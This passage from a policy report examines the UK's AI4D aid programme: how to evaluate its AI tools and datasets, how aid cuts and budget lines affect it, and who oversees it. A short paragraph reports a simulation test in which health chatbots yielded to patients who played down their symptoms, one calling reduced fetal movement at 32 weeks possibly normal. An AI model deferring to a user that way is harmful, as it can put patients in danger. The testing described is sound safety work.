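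J-PAL makes a similar argument in its *March 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter* (2026), which describes a guide, launched at the New Delhi summit, that combines trials of AI with decades of evidence about human behaviour and older technologies. Pratham's AI tool, for example, builds on a teaching method that researchers had already tested. If the AI simply makes that method easier to use, researchers don't have to start again from nothing when a new model comes out.

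Funders can also match the test to the age of the tool, so that they don't spend three years on a trial of something nurses stop using in the first month. *Poverty Action Lab Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH)*, from Scotland's International Development Alliance, advertises a health fund that offers one kind of grant to study whether staff use a new tool safely and another for full impact trials.

Quick simulations can fill some of the time between trials. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play patients in conversations with three health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but sometimes backed down when the patient minimised the symptoms. One agreed that a baby moving less at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal". The researchers revised the chatbots over two to four rounds of testing, which no ordinary trial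 could do. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the testing method, and simulated patients can't show whether anyone gets healthier. Even so, a test like this should be routine after every change of model.

The speed of change therefore justifies designing trials differently, but not skipping them. Evaluators could test the whole service, allow model updates during the trial and record the date of each update. The result would apply to a service that keeps improving, which is closer to what a government would buy.

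### Why datasets, computers and policies are harder to test

Researchers can interview PROMPTS users and withhold the tool from some clinics to create a comparison group. Such a group is much harder to find for the three New Delhi initiatives, which mostly fund work that comes before a tool exists. Their benefits depend on what other people build or decide later.

Researchers cannot withhold an openly licensed speech dataset from a control group of developers, but they can still test its effect on a particular tool. They could train one model with the new recordings and another without them, then randomly assign callers on a farming helpline to one or the other. If farmers using the model trained with the recordings got more useful answers and lost fewer crops, the dataset would have contributed to those gains. The trial would not measure the effects of other uses of the data, including ones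 nobody has thought of yet.

The Cape Town cluster will probably have more applicants than it can serve. If 200 researchers submitted equally good proposals for 100 places, the university could choose by lottery and, two years later, compare those who got places with those who didn't. This would be fair to the applicants and would show whether access led to more finished research or working tools. The comparison would underestimate the benefit of having GPUs if the researchers who missed out rented them elsewhere, and it wouldn't show whether the research helped anyone.

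Policy research is the hardest to test. A national law usually applies to everyone at once, and there are too few countries for a good experiment. A government could introduce a rule in some districts before others, but the Observatory can only suggest this. AI4D is also funding research on how AI affects jobs, productivity and inequality in Africa, with up to four grants of up to CAD 1 million each, according to IDRC. Projects can last 36 months, so one that started in 2026 could run into 2029. Governments may learn from these studies how AI is affecting their economies, but the studies aren't designed to measure how much AI4D contributed.

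## Funding AI while the aid budget shrinks

The UK is due to pay most of the money it promised for AI4D in the same years that it is making its largest cuts to aid yet. The FCDO does not appear to have announced a cut to AI4D, but no published budget protects the programme.

### From 0.5% to 0.3%

In February 2025 the UK government decided to cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. According to ICAI's *UK aid spending to 2029*, total UK aid will fall from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027/28, a drop of 42%. About a fifth of the 2027/28 total will probably go on supporting refugees inside the UK, which counts as aid for their first year in the country.

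The cut is officially temporary. UK Parliament's *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026) records that Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, promised to return aid spending to 0.7% "when fiscal circumstances allow". ICAI found no sign that anyone is planning for this.

Cooper's statement of 19 March 2026 set the FCDO's aid budgets for three years. The table uses the later figures in the FCDO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) and includes the two budgets that could be paying for AI4D.

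| | All FCDO aid programmes | Research and Analysis | Global Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 (spent) | £8,720m | £418.0m | £39.1m |
| 2026/27 (planned) | £6,071m | £306.6m | £23.7m |
| 2027/28 (planned) | £5,484m | £229.3m | £22.1m |
| 2028/29 (planned) | £6,163m | £229.3m | £23.7m |
| Change over the period | −29% | −45% | −39% |

Bond (2025), the network of British development charities, put the totals at £6.8 billion for 2026/27 and £6.19 billion for 2027/28, each about £0.7 billion more than in the annual report. The two sets of figures evidently measure different things. Bond's *ODA allocations for 2026 onwards show the grim reality of aid cuts* (2026) says the March figures are hard to compare with earlier ones.

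The government has cut some kinds of aid much more than others. The FCDO's (2026) assessment of how the cuts affect equality puts the reduction at 22% for aid sent through international bodies such as the World Bank, 42% for programmes managed from London and 44% for research and development. AI4D is managed from London and funds research, so it falls within the kinds of spending being cut most.

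### Which budget pays for AI4D?

The best-known criticism of AI4D's cost comes from Wayan Vota, co-founder of ICTworks. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) compares the FCDO's £53 million for AI4D with its Global Tech budget, which totals £70 million (£24 million, £22 million and £24 million). If Global Tech funds AI4D, the programme takes about half of the only budget line for digital work. Vota says he can't confirm that it does, because the FCDO hasn't published which programmes each budget covers.

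The research budget is the more likely source. IDRC has said that the FCDO's research directorate oversees the funding, and AI4D's *Privacy Notice* calls AI4D a "flagship research programme". AI4D's size also fits the research budget better. It needs close to £12 million a year, which would be only 4% of the £296.1 million that the department for technology and innovation research spent in 2025/26. It would be nearly two-thirds of the £18.2 million spent that year by the Digital Development Cluster, the part of Global Tech with the closest remit.

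The two budgets may share the cost, since the FCDO mentions officials from "relevant divisions", in the plural, when describing how it manages AI4D with IDRC.

If the research budget does pay for AI4D, Vota's comparison greatly overstates how much of the UK's digital budget goes on AI. AI4D's funding would be no safer, though, because the research budget is shrinking faster than Global Tech. Vota (2026) reports in *FCDO Answered 78 Questions. ICT4D Came Up Zero Times* that Nick Dyer, the FCDO's most senior official, told MPs in September that the research programme had been cut by 50%.

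### What is left to spend by March 2029

The FCDO had disbursed £6.46 million of its £53 million by April 2025, leaving £46.5 million for the four financial years to March 2029. That is an average of £11.6 million a year, 1.8 times what it spent in the first year.

The amount needed from April 2026 depends on how much the FCDO paid out in 2025/26. If it paid only as much as in the first year, it would need £13.4 million a year for the last three years. If it paid £15 million, it would need £10.5 million a year. The unexplained £5 million in the £58 million headline figure would add £1.7 million a year if it belongs to AI4D and the FCDO hasn't yet spent it.

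Cutting AI4D by the same proportion as research as a whole would do serious damage. If the FCDO spent £11.6 million on the programme in 2025/26 and then cut the rest of its budget by 44%, AI4D would lose about £15 million, slightly more than the combined published budgets of the three New Delhi initiatives. Projects with signed grants would probably survive, and the loss would fall on work that IDRC had not yet commissioned.

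Ministers have left themselves room to do this. Cooper's statement describes all future plans as "subject to revision", and the FCDO had made few decisions about individual programmes when it published the allocations. Her successors have been firmer about the totals. Kirsty McNeill, the development minister since July 2026, told MPs in September that the March allocations would not be reopened, according to Vota. This protects the research budget from further cuts for now, but rules out a quick rescue for any programme within it.

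The FCDO's new priorities only partly suit AI4D. The department wants to support local solutions, which AI4D says it does, but it also wants to offer expertise instead of grants, and AI4D consists mostly of grants. According to Cooper's statement, research money will go mainly to fragile and conflict-affected places in Africa and in South and West Asia. But the Cape Town cluster is in a G20 country whose direct UK aid will fall to zero by 2028/29, and half of the Observatory's territory is in Southeast Asia. Neither problem threatens the current grants, which go through IDRC rather than country budgets, but both would matter a great deal if AI4D asked for a third phase.

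### Should AI get aid money at all?

The case against funding AI starts with the cuts to other aid. Bond's *New FCDO Annual Report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* calculates that direct aid to fragile and conflict-affected countries will fall by 34% between 2024/25 and 2028/29, even though their share of the total will rise. Somalia will lose 49% and Malawi 90%. The Center for Global Development estimates that 42% of country and regional aid in 2028/29 will go to fragile states other than Ukraine, Sudan, Palestine and Lebanon, whose allocations are protected.

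The FCDO itself expects the cuts to harm people. In Malawi, it says, about 250,000 adolescents a year would lose access to modern contraception, and 20,000 children would risk dropping out of school because school meals would end. Five days after Lammy's speech in New Delhi, 98 leaders of non-governmental organisations signed a joint statement on the cuts, according to Results UK (2026), which campaigns against poverty. Sarah Champion, who chairs the House of Commons International Development Committee, said the changes "make the whole world more vulnerable", as Dunton (2026) reports in *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts*.

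These critics object to the size of the cuts, not to AI4D. Using their figures against AI4D assumes that the money would otherwise reach the people who are losing out, which is the weakest part of the case. Over the two years to 2027/28 the FCDO's programme budget falls by £3.2 billion, and AI4D's £11.6 million a year would make up less than 0.4% of that. If AI4D's money comes from the research budget, cancelling AI4D would most likely free money for other research. It would be fairer to compare AI4D with other research, such as another trial of a malaria drug, but the FCDO has published nothing that would show which does more good.

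A second objection is that people need electricity and an internet connection before they need AI. Vota makes this argument about connectivity. In 2024 the UK promised to help at least 20 countries halve their digital divides by 2030, but he can't find any published funding for this. The July 2026 paper that now guides UK development policy doesn't list digital work among its priorities.

The objection is strong for tools that need a smartphone and a fast connection, but much weaker for PROMPTS, which sends text messages to basic phones. AI4D's money would also make little difference to infrastructure. Assuming it cost £500 to connect a home to electricity, the remaining £46.5 million would connect 93,000 homes. Those families would benefit more certainly than the users of an AI tool that hasn't been built, but Africa's shortage of power would barely change.

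Vota's most specific charge is that AI is displacing other digital work. He notes that nobody mentioned digital development in any of the 78 questions and answers of McNeill's September hearing, while McNeill said that the AI minister wanted to work with her on AI for development. Attention has moved towards AI, but the evidence that money has followed is weak. Global Tech's 39% cut is close to the 42% average for centrally managed programmes, so digital work seems to be losing funding at about the same rate as other centrally managed programmes. AI could still be taking a growing share of the Global Tech budget.

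At £11.6 million a year, AI4D would take about 0.2% of the FCDO's planned programme spending, so cancelling it would save little. But its low cost isn't a reason to fund it, since a department could defend hundreds of small programmes in the same way. The sum is also large relative to the aid some countries receive. It is more than twice the £5 million that the UK plans to give Malawi in 2028/29.

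The FCDO's better argument is that skills and institutions last. It describes AI4D's university laboratories as a "long-term, sustainable approach" to developing local talent. A researcher who learns to build speech models in Kampala keeps that skill after the grant ends. The laboratory may not last as long, because its staff will need new funding from April 2029. By then the UK's aid to each of Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, which all host AI4D laboratories, will have fallen to £5 million, so the FCDO's country offices there will have little money to replace the grant.

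Baroness Chapman, McNeill's predecessor, said she worried about the digital divide and asked how to stop AI's breakthroughs being limited to "the most commercially lucrative areas" (Chapman, 2026, *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference*). This is a better argument for funding unrecorded languages than for funding Swahili, which general models already handle well.

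The FCDO also says that AI4D attracts money from other donors, such as USAID, the Gates Foundation and the French embassy in Ghana. This is the weakest premise in the supporters' case. The money counts as a benefit of AI4D only if the donors would otherwise have kept it or spent it on something less useful. The Gates Foundation was already interested in African languages and might well have funded work on them anyway. Money from other donors can also stop, as USAID's did.

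### Who left and who arrived

It is unclear whether any of USAID's money for the Cape Town project arrived before the agency closed. The university announced the project in March 2026, long after the closure, so it presumably wasn't relying on future American money. In April 2025 the FCDO reported that IDRC was already talking to Canada's foreign ministry about extra funding for compute. The CAD 1.5 million that IDRC announced that June may have replaced some of USAID's money.

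Other governments are unlikely to make up for a British cut. Global aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest fall ever, and ICAI notes that the five biggest donors all announced cuts. IDRC says its five-year partnership with Sweden on the first phase of AI4D ended in 2025. Canada also announced aid cuts in its November 2025 budget. IDRC has committed about £10 million to the current phase and would have to more than double that to cover a £15 million British cut.

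Private funding is growing while the aid budget shrinks. On 15 September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI that serves poorer people as well as richer ones (Hindustan Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*, 2026). That is more than ten times AI4D's total budget, including Canada's share.

The Languages Hub is the most likely of the three initiatives to benefit, because the foundation already funds it. The Observatory may find it harder to replace British money, since policy research has few users that a foundation can count. A much larger private donor could also change who sets priorities. The UK and Canada now jointly make the final decisions on AI4D, and both governments answer to parliaments. If one foundation provides most of the money in this field, African and Asian researchers will have to design projects that suit it,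 and voters will have no say in what it funds.

### The Science Breakthroughs programme

The UK has also started a second AI programme, AI for Development Science Breakthroughs, a joint effort of the FCDO and the UK's science and technology ministry. Chapman announced it on 20 May 2026, two months after the allocations, calling it a "modest investment" but giving no sum. FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes an "inception programme" of three to five projects with small amounts of funding, meant to test how far AI can speed up research and to attract larger investors.

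The projects will cover weather forecasting and hazard warnings, hardier crops, and drug discovery. AI4D mostly pays for people, data and institutions in poorer countries, while the new programme pays for work on particular scientific questions. The two programmes could help each other. A team working on malaria drugs could train its models on the Cape Town cluster, and researchers from AI4D's laboratories could join projects that well-equipped universities would otherwise run alone. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* says that the programme builds on AI4D and that local expertise will shape it, but names no African or Asian partner.

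The new programme also belongs to the FCDO's main research portfolio, so it competes with AI4D for funding if AI4D's money comes from the same shrinking budget. At the new programme's present size, the competition is minor. Even at an assumed £1 million each, five projects would cost less than half of what AI4D needs in one year. The competition would become serious if the first projects went well and the FCDO wanted to expand them in 2028, just as AI4D's supporters were asking for a third phase. Ministers may find it easier to announce a new drug than another three years of salaries at a university laboratory.

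### Who will check?

In 2025/26 the government reviewed whether to keep the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the watchdog that could examine AI4D from outside, and decided in March to keep it. From April 2026 it has 40% less money for its programme of reviews, and its budget for staff and running costs has fallen by more than 40% after inflation, according to ICAI. In August 2025 ministers had widened its remit to include the UK's partnerships, expertise and policy influence.

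The 40% cut is measured against the previous budget, not against what the watchdog, ICAI, spent. The FCDO plans to give ICAI £1.68 million a year for its programme, slightly more than the £1.52 million it used in 2025/26, when uncertainty about its future delayed its work. Having fewer staff may therefore limit ICAI more than having less money for reviews. ICAI says it will publish fewer reviews.

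AI4D was always unlikely to get its own ICAI review. ICAI paid outside suppliers an average of about £329,000 for each of its three full reviews in 2025/26. At that price, a review of AI4D would use a fifth of ICAI's new annual programme budget to examine about 0.2% of the FCDO's spending. ICAI's topics for 2026/27 include violence against women, refugee host countries and the UK as a lender and investor, but not AI. Its planned review of development partnerships could use AI4D as a case study, which would cost much less than a separate review.

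An outside review can change a programme. After ICAI examined the £500 million Blue Planet Fund, the government ended projects that did little to reduce poverty. The government fully accepted 16 of the 18 recommendations that ICAI made in 2025/26 and partly accepted the other two.

Without a review, the job falls mainly to MPs, charities and journalists, who depend on what the FCDO publishes. Bond says the FCDO has declined requests for more detail and released its country allocations on the day Parliament rose for the summer. An MP could still ask in a written question how much the FCDO has paid to AI4D each year, which budget the money came from and how much it plans to pay by March 2029.
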